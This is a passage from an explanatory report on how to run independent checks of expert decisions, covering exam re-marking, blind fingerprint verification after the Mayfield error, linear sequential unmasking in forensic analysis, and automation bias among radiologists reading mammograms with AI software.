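The English paper carried only 40 marks, so an average difference of 5.64 is substantial. Part of it arose because the experienced examiners were more generous, awarding about three marks more on average than the first examiners when they could not see the original marks. When they could see them, the gap shrank to less than one mark. An exam board that used only open re-marking might never have discovered that its examiners were applying different standards. Showing the original marks did not save time either, since examiners got through five or six scripts an hour in both conditions.

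Closer agreement between examiners doesn't show that their marks are right. Fearnley (2005), in *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, asked whether the average of two examiners' marks came closer to a senior examiner's mark than a single examiner's mark did. In each subject, some examiners saw a partner's marks on 100 scripts, and others saw clean copies of the same scripts. Averaging helped only slightly. When the second examiner could see the first marks, the gain among pairs chosen on past performance was about half as large in English and disappeared in Business Studies.

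Ofqual compared whole procedures, using 280 scripts from three exams and 32 examiners. In one procedure, an examiner reviewed the script with the original marks visible. In another, an examiner marked a clean copy and the new mark replaced the old one. In a third, two examiners marked clean copies separately and then discussed any differences. Ofqual estimated the right mark for each script by averaging all the marks examiners had given it independently.

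Two clean marks followed by discussion came closest to the estimate, with 86% of results within two marks of it, compared with 74% of the original marks. The open review came second, about 5 or 6 percentage points behind. The single clean re-mark did worse than the open review, even though the estimate came from clean marks, which should have favoured the re-mark.

If a clean re-mark replaces the original, the result depends on one person, who may overlook a point that the first examiner noticed. In an open review, the second examiner can build on the first one's work but risks copying its mistakes. The most accurate procedure hid the other examiner's marks at first and then used both sets. Likewise, the value of a blind check comes from comparing the two decisions, and an organisation loses that value if it simply replaces the first decision with the second.

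## How to run a blind check: fingerprint verification

Fingerprint examiners follow a sequence called ACE-V: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. In the analysis, an examiner studies the print from the crime scene, called the latent print, on its own. The examiner traces how the ridges flow and where single ridges end or split, looks for signs that the finger slid or pressed too hard, and decides whether there is enough reliable detail for a comparison. In the comparison, the examiner sets the latent print beside a print from a known person. In the evaluation, the examiner reaches one of three conclusions: identification (the same finger left both prints), exclusion (different fingers left them) or inconclusive. In the verification, a second examiner, called the verifier, repeats the first three steps.

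Verifiers usually receive more than the two prints. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2011) describes how a supervisor at the FBI laboratory chose the verifier and gave them the first examiner's notes and unmarked photographs. The verifier therefore knew the first examiner's conclusion and which finger to look at before starting the analysis. The FBI required verification for every identification and made it optional for exclusions and inconclusive results.

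These rules were stricter than the laboratory's rules in 2004, when first examiners could choose their own verifiers and consult them, and verifiers recorded only a signature.

### The Mayfield error

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. According to a 2006 report by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI's database search returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. On 19 March an examiner concluded that Mayfield had left the print. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed.

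On 13 April the FBI learned that Spanish examiners had compared the prints and reported a negative result. The FBI laboratory told investigators that it was "absolutely confident", and on 6 May agents arrested Mayfield. A court-appointed independent expert agreed with the match on 19 May. That day, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI withdrew the identification on 24 May.

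In *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, a chapter of the 2006 report, investigators trace the error partly to an extraordinary resemblance between Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints. The first examiner had marked 15 features that seemed to agree between the latent print and Mayfield's. Ten matched real features of Daoud's finger, in nearly the same arrangement as on Mayfield's, but the other five had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. The investigators concluded that the examiner had seen these five in Mayfield's clear print and then read them into blurred parts of the latent print, which they call circular reasoning. None of the five was among the seven features he had marked before he ran the search.

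Such lookalikes are a known hazard of database searches. One fingerprint examiner told the investigators that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications during 14 years on a professional board that investigated complaints. All but one involved a candidate from a computer search.

Reviewers disagree about whether the open check was also to blame. The FBI invited seven outside experts to review the case, and several thought that knowledge of the first conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. They described a laboratory in which "to disagree was not an expected response". The Inspector General found too little evidence to agree with them. The verifier declined an interview and had left no notes, so nobody could reconstruct his reasoning. But he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints rather than rely on digital copies, and he did not depend on the first examiner for assignments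 or promotion. The unit chief admitted that his respect for his two colleagues had biased him, but he had only reviewed their results and was not acting as a formal verifier.

The Inspector General also gave weight to the court's expert, who had no FBI colleague to protect and still made the same mistake. His error is good evidence that the prints were misleading, but it is only weak support for open checking because he also knew which conclusion he was reviewing. He later described when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Everyone who confirmed the match knew that someone else had already made it, so the case cannot show whether a blind verifier, faced with the same ten features, would have caught the error.

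FBI verifiers rarely objected, which is a more telling sign of weakness. The unit chief had not had to settle any disputes since taking the post in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. That could reflect careful first examiners as well as weak checking. By 2011, after the laboratory had changed its procedures, every examiner the Inspector General's staff interviewed for the follow-up report had been involved in at least a few disagreements.

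### What a blind verifier receives

After the Mayfield case, the FBI introduced blind verification, mainly for "single conclusions", which are cases where the laboratory has identified, excluded or found inconclusive only one latent print. A single identification is risky because no other matching print supports it. The FBI gives these identifications both an open and a blind check.

*A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications* (Wortman, 2018) describes a six-month trial in which fingerprint examiners at the US Army's criminal investigation laboratory verified every comparison conclusion blind, in real cases.

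| | FBI open check, 2011 | FBI blind check, 2011 | Army trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions checked | Identifications; others optional | Mainly single conclusions of any type | All comparison conclusions |
| First examiner's conclusion and markings | Shown | Hidden | Hidden |
| Sign that a database search produced the candidate | Shown in the case notes | Photographs replace the search system's screen images | Hidden |

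A blind check begins with choosing the verifier. At the FBI, a supervisor picks someone from a different team, who is less likely to have overheard colleagues discussing the case.

The package sent to Army verifiers contained only the latent prints and the known prints that the first examiner had compared with them. The laboratory withheld the first examiner's markings and conclusions, and the known person's connection to the case, such as "victim". It also withheld the source of the known prints, so a verifier would not learn that a database search had picked out this candidate. That removes one way the software could influence both examiners. Withholding the source works best when the laboratory also sends out comparisons with suspects and victims, as the Army did, because the verifier then can't assume that the known prints came from a database search.

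Verifiers could ask for information that helps them read a print, such as the surface it came from or the substance that formed it. A rough or curved surface can distort ridges, so an examiner may need to know about it. The known person's role in the case does not affect how the ridges look.

The verifier then carries out the analysis, comparison and evaluation. The FBI has its blind verifiers document this work in their own notes and on their own unmarked photographs. In the Army trial, the two examiners compared their conclusions only after the verifier had finished. They noted any difference and resolved it through the laboratory's usual procedure for conflicts. If FBI examiners agree on an identification only after discussing a conflict, the laboratory sends the identification to a blind verifier before reporting it.

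The Army laboratory recorded how often the examiners' conclusions conflicted, how much time verification took, and how the procedure affected relations between colleagues. Wortman's published abstract gives no figures for any of these, so a laboratory that wants to budget for blind checks would do well to run a short trial of its own. Kelley, Murrie and colleagues (2016) set out to measure how often verification changes the first examiner's conclusion at a large laboratory in Houston.

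CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, has observed growing interest in the method at laboratories of different sizes. It has been reviewing the published procedures of accredited laboratories to learn how many use blinding.

### How the answer leaks

If a laboratory sends only identifications for verification, a verifier who receives a package knows that the first examiner found a match, even if the laboratory has removed every mark and name from the package. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, therefore argue that a truly blind check requires a mix of conclusion types.

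The mix of conclusions sent for verification determines how easily a verifier can guess the first examiner's conclusion. If 10% of packages contain something other than an identification, a verifier who always assumes a match will be right about the first conclusion 90% of the time. In the test by Ulery and colleagues, examiners made an identification in 36.5% of comparisons where they judged the latent print good enough to identify someone. If a laboratory had that mix and sent everything for verification, the same assumption would be right only about a third of the time.

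Smaller clues can also reveal the answer. FBI verifiers receive one clean photograph of the latent print, because the number of copies could suggest that the first examiner had made an identification. A screen image from the search system would show that the software had proposed the match. Verifiers may also be able to tell which check is blind. An early FBI proposal called for one blind verification per case report, followed by ordinary verification of the other identifications. In *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses*, another chapter of the 2006 report, the investigators object that verifiers would know which check was the blind one and might examine that pair of prints carefully but relax for the rest.

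Reviews of old cases have the same weakness. After the Mayfield error, the FBI looked for identifications that rested on a single latent print and a database search. It had 174 of them checked blind, and the verifiers confirmed every one. But all 174 were identifications, so any verifier who knew the purpose of the review also knew the first conclusion. Even if none of them knew, finding no errors in 174 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.7%.

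FBI examiners told the Inspector General's staff that they could not guess the first conclusion from a blind package. A laboratory can test this by asking verifiers to write down a guess before they open the images. If the verifiers do better than someone who always names the most common conclusion, something in the procedure is revealing the first conclusion.

### Decoys and real exclusions

The early FBI proposal would have used decoys to hide which two prints the first examiner had matched. The verifier would have received those prints along with another latent print and another known print. Up to 10% of the packages would have contained difficult comparisons with no matching prints.

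The Inspector General liked the idea but wanted two changes. The laboratory should include non-matching pairs in a small share of all verifications, so that a verifier could never assume a colleague had already found a match, and someone other than the first examiner should choose the decoys.

Good decoys are hard to find. If the extra prints look nothing like the real pair, the verifier can see at a glance which two belong together and confirm the match without examining them carefully. One of the Inspector General's fingerprint consultants warned that prints from different people are rarely hard to tell apart. FBI staff tried to build a set of realistic decoys but found the work difficult and slow.

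The FBI laboratory chose to use real cases instead. Its blind verifiers check single exclusions and single inconclusive results as well as single identifications, even when the laboratory has already matched several other prints in the case to the same person and one more exclusion seems hardly worth checking. The laboratory includes exclusions and inconclusive results partly so that verifiers regularly receive packages without an identification.

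Checking a real exclusion can uncover a mistake, whereas a decoy only tests or motivates the verifier. But real exclusions can also be too easy. If most are obvious at first sight, a verifier will soon learn that two prints that look alike have probably already led to an identification. A laboratory should therefore include close calls, such as exclusions that the first examiner found difficult and comparisons that were inconclusive.

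### What an independent examiner would catch

Ulery and colleagues provide the best indication here of how well blind verification could work. They recruited 169 examiners and gave each about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. The other 224 were difficult pairs from different people, which the researchers found by searching an FBI database of more than 58 million people. An average of 23 examiners worked separately on each pair, so the researchers could see how often a second examiner would have repeated a first one's mistake.

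Examiners in the test made two kinds of error. A false positive is identifying the wrong person, which corresponds to missing the search's error when a database search has proposed that person. A false negative is excluding the right person, which corresponds to a false alarm.

Examiners made six false positives in 4,083 comparisons, a rate of 0.1%, and no two examiners made the same one. In five of the six cases, a large majority of the other examiners correctly excluded the person. Ulery and colleagues conclude that blind verification should be highly effective against false positives.

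That conclusion rests on only six errors. If the pairs involved had the average number of examiners, the researchers had about 130 other opinions on them. None of those opinions repeated an error, but that result is compatible with a second examiner repeating about 2% of errors. The rate could be much higher for a pair as similar as the one in the Mayfield case. The test does support the argument that most false positives come from something specific to one examiner on one occasion.

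The surface of the object may also contribute to false positives. Four of the five latent prints that led to them came from galvanised metal, and technicians had developed these prints with glue vapour and light grey powder. In many of these images, some or all of the ridges were light instead of dark. This is a good reason to let a blind verifier ask about the surface and the processing.

False negatives were far more common than false positives, at 7.5% of comparisons between matching prints, and 85% of examiners made at least one. Different examiners also tended to make them on the same pairs. Of the 18 examiners who saw one badly distorted known print, 15 wrongly excluded the person and none made the correct identification.

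A single examiner excluded the right person in 5.3% of all matching pairs, including those where the examiner thought the latent print unusable. If errors were independent, two examiners would both make this mistake on about 0.3% of pairs. Ulery and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 0.85%. Out of 1,000 matching pairs, one examiner would make the mistake on 53, and a blind second examiner would repeat it on 8 or 9 of those and disagree with the first on the rest, about 84%.

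The r used earlier for overlapping misses is about 0.11 here, between low and moderate dependence on the THERP scale. The examiners never saw each other's work, so this dependence comes from prints that many people misjudge.

A second examiner who disagrees with a wrong exclusion does not necessarily correct it. The examiner may find the comparison inconclusive or the latent print unusable, which alerts the laboratory to a problem without revealing the right answer.

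A second person also seems to catch more errors than the same person looking again. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 of the examiners about seven months later on pairs they had seen before, without telling them the pairs were repeats. Another 42 examiners took a separate retest of their errors. Examiners repeated none of the four false positives in these retests, but they repeated 30% of their false negatives. A different examiner would repeat roughly 16% of false negatives. The two percentages come from slightly different groups and calculations, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

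### The price of checking exclusions

Verifying only identifications does not catch false negatives, and neither does the Indiana face-recognition policy. Sending exclusions for a blind check as well would hide the first decision from the verifier and recover some of these missed matches, but it would take a lot of work.

In the 2011 test, about one exclusion in nine was wrong, because more than half of the comparisons involved matching prints. True matches are much rarer when an examiner goes through a list of candidates from a database. If one candidate in 20 were the right person, and examiners formally excluded every candidate they ruled out, then at the test's error rates about one exclusion in 220 would be wrong. Checking all of these exclusions would be a poor use of time in most cases.

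One option is to check the exclusions that examiners rated as difficult. Ulery and colleagues found that difficulty ratings were a good guide to accuracy, but examiners had still rated 13 of 450 false negatives as very easy or obvious. A laboratory could therefore check most of the difficult exclusions and a random sample of the easy ones.

Blind checking will also reveal many disagreements in which neither examiner has named or excluded the wrong person. Examiners often differ over whether a print contains enough detail to support a conclusion. In 23% of decisions on matching prints, the examiner did not make an identification even though at least one other examiner had correctly done so. Disagreements may rise suddenly after a laboratory introduces blind checks because, under open checking, the second examiner had gone along with the first on borderline prints. The rise need not mean that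 the laboratory's examiners have become less accurate.

### What experts do when they see a conclusion

Seeing a colleague's conclusion does not always make verifiers agree with it, which complicates the case for blinding. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) found this in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, in which they divided fingerprint specialists into three groups. The control group compared prints with no information about them. The second group received a report suggesting a conclusion for each comparison. In the third, an internationally known fingerprint expert presented the case and the conclusions as his own.

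The suggestions influenced the specialists but did not cause them to make more errors. Those who had seen a suggested conclusion gave fewer definite answers than the control group, and fewer wrong ones. When the researchers ran a similar experiment with laypeople, the suggestions had a stronger effect and tended to produce mistakes, especially when the suggested conclusion was wrong.

The specialists' caution has a drawback, because a verifier who answers "inconclusive" may fail to confirm a correct identification. It is also unclear whether they would be as cautious at work, since people in an experiment may be more on their guard than a verifier with a pile of routine cases from a trusted colleague. In the English screening programme, second readers did copy their colleagues' recalls in ordinary work, over a very large number of women.

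Verifiers who see the first conclusion might agree too readily or become reluctant to commit, so a laboratory that uses open checks should watch for both effects. Agreement rates alone would not separate these effects from real differences in the prints. The laboratory could give verifiers similar sets of comparisons under blind and open checks, then compare how often they report identifications, exclusions and inconclusive findings under each.

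## Controlling the order in which a checker sees information

A blind check hides a colleague's conclusion, but the verifier still has to look at the candidate's fingerprint, which can also be misleading. In the Mayfield case, the first examiner read features of Mayfield's clear print into blurred parts of the latent print. A blind verifier comparing the same two prints side by side could have made the same mistake. Forensic scientists have developed procedures to prevent this error, in which the examiner sees the evidence in a fixed order and records a judgement before each new item.

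### Sequential unmasking for DNA mixtures

*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed the first version for DNA analysis. A DNA profile lists the variants, called alleles, that a person carries at certain places in the genome. A sample from a crime scene may contain DNA from several people, or so little that some alleles don't show up, which analysts call dropout. The analyst has to decide which signals are real, how many people contributed and what might be missing.

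An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile can interpret an ambiguous DNA sample to fit it. The analyst can treat a faint signal as real if the suspect has that allele and as noise if not. If the suspect has an allele that is absent from the sample, the analyst can attribute its absence to dropout. This reasoning is circular, because the analyst uses the suspect's profile to interpret the sample and then treats the match as evidence against the suspect.

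Krane and colleagues warn that this bias can also make the accompanying statistics misleading. Suppose a profile covers ten independent locations, and 30% of people would fit the sample at each one. About one person in 170,000 would fit at all ten. If the analyst excuses a mismatch at any one location, about one person in 7,000 would fit. Reporting the first figure anyway would make the match look about 24 times rarer than it is.

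Sequential unmasking divides the work between a case manager, who knows about the case, and an analyst, who doesn't. The analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample alone and writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person. The laboratory then reveals the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim of a sexual assault. The analyst works out what those profiles don't account for, updates the criteria and calculates how common matching people are in the population. The analyst sees the suspects' profiles only after these steps. Krane and colleagues point out that analysts already interpret samples without a suspect's profile when a database search later identifies the suspect.

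### Limits on changing the first analysis

Under sequential unmasking, analysts could still change any part of their first interpretation after seeing the suspect's profile, as long as they documented the change. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, object that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. They didn't want to forbid changes either, because a reference sample can alert an examiner to a genuine oversight. Their compromise, linear sequential unmasking (LSU), applies to comparisons in general and has four steps:

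1. The examiner studies the trace (the material from the crime scene) without seeing the reference material (the sample from a known person).
2. The examiner records the features of the trace and how confident they are in each judgement.
3. The examiner sees the reference material and makes the comparison.
4. The examiner may revise the first analysis only within set limits, and documents every change.

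"Linear" means that the reasoning runs from the evidence to the suspect and not back again.

Dror and colleagues suggest several ways to limit changes to an analysis. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, perhaps as a proportion of the whole analysis, or let examiners add features but not delete them. It could also let examiners revise tentative judgements but forbid changes to confident ones, or require a blind review by a colleague first. If an examiner records low confidence for much of the trace, several examiners can analyse it separately and then agree on a reading before any of them sees the reference material.

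The Mayfield case shows why the choice of limit matters. The examiner marked seven features before the database search and at least eight more afterwards, including all five that had no counterpart on the real source's finger. A rule that permitted additions but not deletions would have allowed all five. A rule based on confidence might have too, because the examiner could not have rated features he had not yet marked. A cap on changes would at least have drawn attention to the case. The seven features may have been only those selected for the search, so a full analysis might have started with more. Even so, a fingerprint laboratory should examine additions in blurred areas at least as closely as deletions.

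### Ranking information with LSU-E

LSU was designed for tasks in which an examiner compares two things, such as fingerprints or bullets. In 2021 Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version, LSU-E, for forensic decisions of any kind, including those of pathologists and digital investigators. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues explain in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (2022) that LSU dealt only with bias, whereas LSU-E is also meant to make decisions more consistent. They cite a retest by Ulery and colleagues in which fingerprint examiners reached a different conclusion 10% of the time.

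LSU-E orders information by three criteria: biasing power (how strongly an item could push the examiner towards a particular conclusion), objectivity (how little its meaning depends on who interprets it) and relevance (how essential it is to the task). Examiners start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, and they should never receive irrelevant information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a pathologist, who would examine the body before hearing anything else about the death.

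Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet. The user, ideally a case manager who screens information before the examiner sees it, names each item of information and its source. The user then rates the item's biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance from 1 to 5. A high score on any of the three is a reason to delay or withhold the item. The user also explains the ratings and notes how the laboratory will limit the item's influence. The table shows the completed worksheet for the Mayfield case, using the ratings that Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest for each type of information.

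| Item and source | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent print, from the bag of detonators | 1 | 3 | 1 | Analyse and document first |
| Mayfield's known prints, from the database | 4 | 4 | 1 | Show after the latent print analysis |
| Ranks and scores, from the search software | 4 | 4 | 3 | Hide until the examiner has recorded a decision |
| Mayfield's background, from investigators | 4 | 4 | 5 | Withhold |
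| First examiner's conclusion, from a colleague | 4 | 3 | 5 | Withhold from the verifier |

The ratings are starting points. Quigley-McBride and colleagues would give a poor latent print up to 5 for subjectivity, and a rating that high might suit the blurred parts of this print.

Hiding the candidates' ranks from the analyst who compares the prints takes a second person. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that one analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates before another compares them with the latent print. The second analyst records a decision before seeing the ranks and scores, and must document and justify any later change to it.

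The worksheet has no formula for combining the three ratings, and adding them up would be a mistake. Mayfield's known prints total 9, but so would a completely irrelevant item (5) with low biasing power and subjectivity (2 each), and the examiner needs the prints and not the other item. Laboratories can set cut-offs above which an item never reaches the examiner, but Quigley-McBride and colleagues do not specify the values.

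Some work is hard to fit into such an order. According to *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on crime scene examination, it remains unclear how investigators could apply LSU-E at a scene.

### Where a second checker should meet the first decision and the score

Quigley-McBride and colleagues consider a colleague's decision completely irrelevant to a verifier and search rankings partly relevant. They don't combine the two into a sequence for second checkers. The following sequence is an inference from their ratings and the steps of LSU, not a published procedure:

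1. The second checker examines the latent print alone and records its features, with a confidence rating for each.
2. The second checker sees the candidate's print, without the rank, the score or any sign of the first checker's opinion, and records a conclusion.
3. A coordinator locks that record and compares it with the first checker's conclusion.
4. If the case needs further discussion, the coordinator reveals the software's score and then the first checker's notes. The second checker enters any change as a separate record.

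Only the conclusion from the second step counts as an independent check. If the organisation keeps only the final version, nobody can tell from the files whether the checker agreed with a colleague from the start or changed their conclusion to match after seeing the colleague's opinion.

A misleading score could sway both checkers, which is a good reason not to show them the score at all. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that people judged a face more similar to a perpetrator's when they believed the software had given it a high score, although the scores were random.

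The same order suits other automated outputs. For example, a clerk would type an invoice total before seeing the software's figure, and would see a colleague's decision only after that, if at all.

LSU protects one person's reasoning and can be used by an examiner working alone, whereas blind verification protects the independence of two people's conclusions. A verifier could follow every step of LSU while knowing from the start that a senior colleague had declared a match. A verifier who knew nothing of the colleague's opinion could still begin with the suspect's clear print and reason backwards from it.

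Combining blind checking with a linear approach should make the two checkers less likely to make the same error, because a very similar print from the wrong person can lead two blind examiners into the same circular reasoning. The FBI adopted both measures after the Mayfield error. *Biased and Biasing* quotes an assessment that the laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach at least partly in response to the Inspector General's findings on circular reasoning.

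### Combining LSU with a machine's likelihood ratio

Fire investigators send debris to a laboratory to find out whether it contains petrol or another ignitable liquid. Under the usual US standard, the analyst reports a category without an error rate. *Decision theory and linear sequential unmasking in forensic fire debris analysis* (Whitehead, Williams and Sigman, 2022) proposes a workflow that combines linear sequential unmasking (LSU) with databases of liquids and burnt materials, and with likelihood ratios from machine learning. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the debris contains an ignitable liquid, divided by their probability if it does not.

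The analyst rates how strongly each sample suggests an ignitable liquid, and a threshold turns that rating into a positive or negative result. To set the thresholds, three analysts each rated 20 samples whose contents were known. Each analyst's ratings produced a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of positive samples found against the share of negative samples wrongly called positive at every possible threshold.

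The best point on the curve depends on what each kind of error costs. For an accurate likelihood ratio, decision theory gives this rule:

report a positive if likelihood ratio × prior odds > cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a false negative

The prior odds are the odds that a sample contains an ignitable liquid before anyone tests it. If half of all samples do, the prior odds are 1. At those odds, if a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, the laboratory should report a positive only when the likelihood ratio is above 10.

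Personal curves help because two analysts may mean different things by "strong evidence". They could also show whether two checkers who disagree see different things in the data or just use different thresholds. Twenty samples give only a rough curve, though. If ten contained an ignitable liquid, one more miss would lower the analyst's catch rate by 10 percentage points.

Anyone adapting this workflow for a second check must decide when the analyst sees the machine's ratio. If analysts see it before they give their own rating, the curve measures the analyst and the software together. Having analysts rate both before and after seeing the ratio would separate the two.

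### Objections to acting without better evidence

The first objections came soon after the 2008 proposal. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, agreed that a suspect's profile should not influence an analyst, but pointed out that nobody knew how often it did, and that without that figure nobody could tell whether the new procedure helped. Krane and colleagues replied that the effects of expectation are among the best-established findings in psychology, and that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts were immune.

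Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at Canada's border agency, reviewed the studies they cited. Several tested only students, and one study of 180 mental health experts found no significant bias. Two studies tested qualified fingerprint examiners, but only five in one and six in the other, and the biasing information mostly moved them towards exclusion. Ostrum thought it unwise to introduce a remedy before anyone understood the problem.

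Krane and colleagues replied that some of the "students" in the handwriting experiment were professionals: four of the 12 participants were examiners whom courts had accepted as experts. Four of the six people who received suggestive case information wrongly attributed forged cheques to the suspect, while all six who received none correctly cleared their suspects. But the group given the information compared the cheques with one person's handwriting, while the other group compared them with three people's, so the case information may not explain the difference.

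They also cited the study of six fingerprint examiners, in which one of 48 decisions changed from an exclusion to an identification. They considered this error rate, about 2%, high enough to justify action. With so few decisions, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 11%, even before allowing for the small number of examiners.

Their stronger argument is that a wrong identification can do great harm, while changing the order of work has virtually no downside. The second claim is plausible for a DNA laboratory that only has to interpret one sample before another. LSU-E takes more work, because someone has to screen the information, fill in the worksheet and shuffle the candidates.

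The evidence that context can bias forensic judgements has grown since then. Quigley-McBride and colleagues list studies from 16 forensic fields, but they selected studies that had found an effect, so the list cannot show how common bias is. The evidence on circular reasoning is mixed. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which a known print influenced the analysis of a latent print, while Ostrum cited an experiment with 48 forensic science students in which having the known print made no difference. None of this evidence shows whether changing the order helps, which was Wells's other question.

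### Experiments on the order of information

LSU-E also drew letters and commentaries. *Re: Letter to the Editor* (Freeman and Strömmer, 2021) opens by describing LSU-E as a practicable approach to reducing bias and noise. A sharper exchange followed the first experiment to test LSU-E's central idea in criminal risk assessment.

In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, most with no experience of risk assessment, to judge how likely a fictitious sex offender was to reoffend. Participants used a standard scale based on age and criminal record, which put his risk below average. Some also read information that the scale does not use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim. Participants then said whether their own assessment would be above, below or equal to the scale's result.

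| Information beyond what the scale needs | Participants who departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Shown before they used the scale | 76% |
| Shown after they used the scale | 72% |

Almost all the departures were upwards. Showing the extra information later made little difference, and the data fitted "no benefit" about 7.5 times better than "some benefit". Without the quarter of participants who had used the scale incorrectly, that ratio fell to 2.75, so a small benefit remains possible.

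Kukucka and Quigley-McBride argued that the experiment was not a fair test of LSU-E because it showed participants irrelevant information late, whereas under LSU-E assessors should never see it. They also objected that the researchers told participants the correct score, which would not happen in practice, and that the design could not reveal how each person's judgement changed. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere reply that psychological assessors have little guidance on which information to use, so these assessors probably often take irrelevant details into account. They explain that they gave everyone the correct score so that all participants started from the same point. They accept that future studies should use experts and examine how judgements change, and that other parts of LSU-E, such as documenting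 changes, still need testing.

The experiment also differs from LSU in that participants gave their own assessment only after reading the extra information, although they had completed the scale beforehand. This meant they had no earlier judgement to defend and no limit on revising one. An organisation would create the same conditions by showing a second checker the first decision last, then asking for a single verdict. The results suggest that this would be little better than showing the decision at the start.

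Checkers who commit to a judgement first may still be swayed by what they learn later. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants decided how people with a single gunshot wound had died. Those who had first reached a conclusion from the autopsy changed it to fit the background information. The researchers suggest that order matters little when the autopsy reveals very little or almost everything. Late information can even have more influence than early information. In *Identification at the crime scene*, 48 English investigators examined a simulated murder scene. Learning whom the traces matched affected their account of the crime more if they had already formed one.

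General research on order effects has found that people can give extra weight to either the first or the last information they receive. Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, found that physicians gave more weight to what they learned last, whether they made one judgement at the end or one after each item. In *Biased processing of ambiguous symptoms*, people interpreted unclear symptoms to fit the diagnosis that the first symptom suggested. When they rated their beliefs at each step, they gave recent evidence more weight, which partly counteracted this bias. Giving recent evidence more weight would help an examiner who had misread the trace, but it could mislead a second checker whose most recent evidence is a colleague's opinion.

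LSU's limits on changes are meant to contain that influence, but Dror and colleagues support them with reasoning rather than an experiment comparing different limits. Withholding information has better support, since participants in the risk experiment who never saw the irrelevant information stayed closest to the scale. A second checker who doesn't need the first decision should therefore not see it. If a later step requires it, the organisation should treat the judgement the checker recorded before seeing it as the second check.

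## Whether and when checkers should see the machine's output

Two checkers who don't see each other's decisions can still make the same mistake if the same wrong output misleads both. For example, if software leaves a tumour unmarked, each radiologist may search that part of the scan less carefully.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured how strong this influence can be. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme examined 60 mammogram cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial program that marks suspicious areas and scores them. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the program got wrong, including 14 cancers it had failed to mark. The readers found a median of 71% of those 14 cancers alone and 39% with the software.

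Suppose two such readers work blind to each other, either can recall the woman, and their misses are otherwise independent. Without the software, both would miss 0.29 × 0.29 = 8% of these cancers. With it, both would miss 0.61 × 0.61 = 37%. The pair's catch rate falls from 92% to 63%, although neither reader has influenced the other. An organisation that estimates its checkers' miss rates from work without the machine will therefore overestimate how well they perform with it.

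False marks did less harm than missing marks. Specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 cases where the software had marked something harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of ten readers saw something suspicious when working alone. Only two did with the software, which marked three areas but scored none above 35%. The low scores may have reassured the others.

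Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists the study's limits: it tested one company's software, included few cases that the software had correctly left unmarked, and used readers with little experience working with AI. The drop in sensitivity also applies only to cancers that the software misses, which were far more common in the test than they should be in practice.

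### Two blind readers with the same software

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested a double-reading procedure. Two radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and the second was blind to the first's assessment. If either flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Six weeks later, the radiologists repeated the whole procedure with an AI system's score and marks on the screen.

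| After discussion | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 379 | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) |
| Healthy women recalled, of 379 | 124 (33%) | 53 (14%) |

With the software, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found earlier without it, and found 16 they had missed. Before the discussions, at least one reader had flagged 318 cancers without the software and 295 with it. The readers then dismissed 11 of these cancers during the discussions in each session, so the whole net loss of 23 arose while they were working separately, and hiding the first reading from the second reader did not prevent it.

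The readers deferred to the AI mostly on doubtful findings. After seeing its result, readers in one reading position withdrew 30% of the cases they had put in the lowest suspicious category, and those in the other withdrew 48%. Most of those withdrawals were correct.

Without the software, these radiologists recalled a third of the healthy women, more than any screening programme could. They had probably become quicker to flag cases because so many of the women had cancer. The company's software was set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and it moved their threshold for recall back towards that standard. A programme might welcome this change, but it should know that the software's setting can shift both readers' thresholds at once.

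### Four ways to show or hide the output

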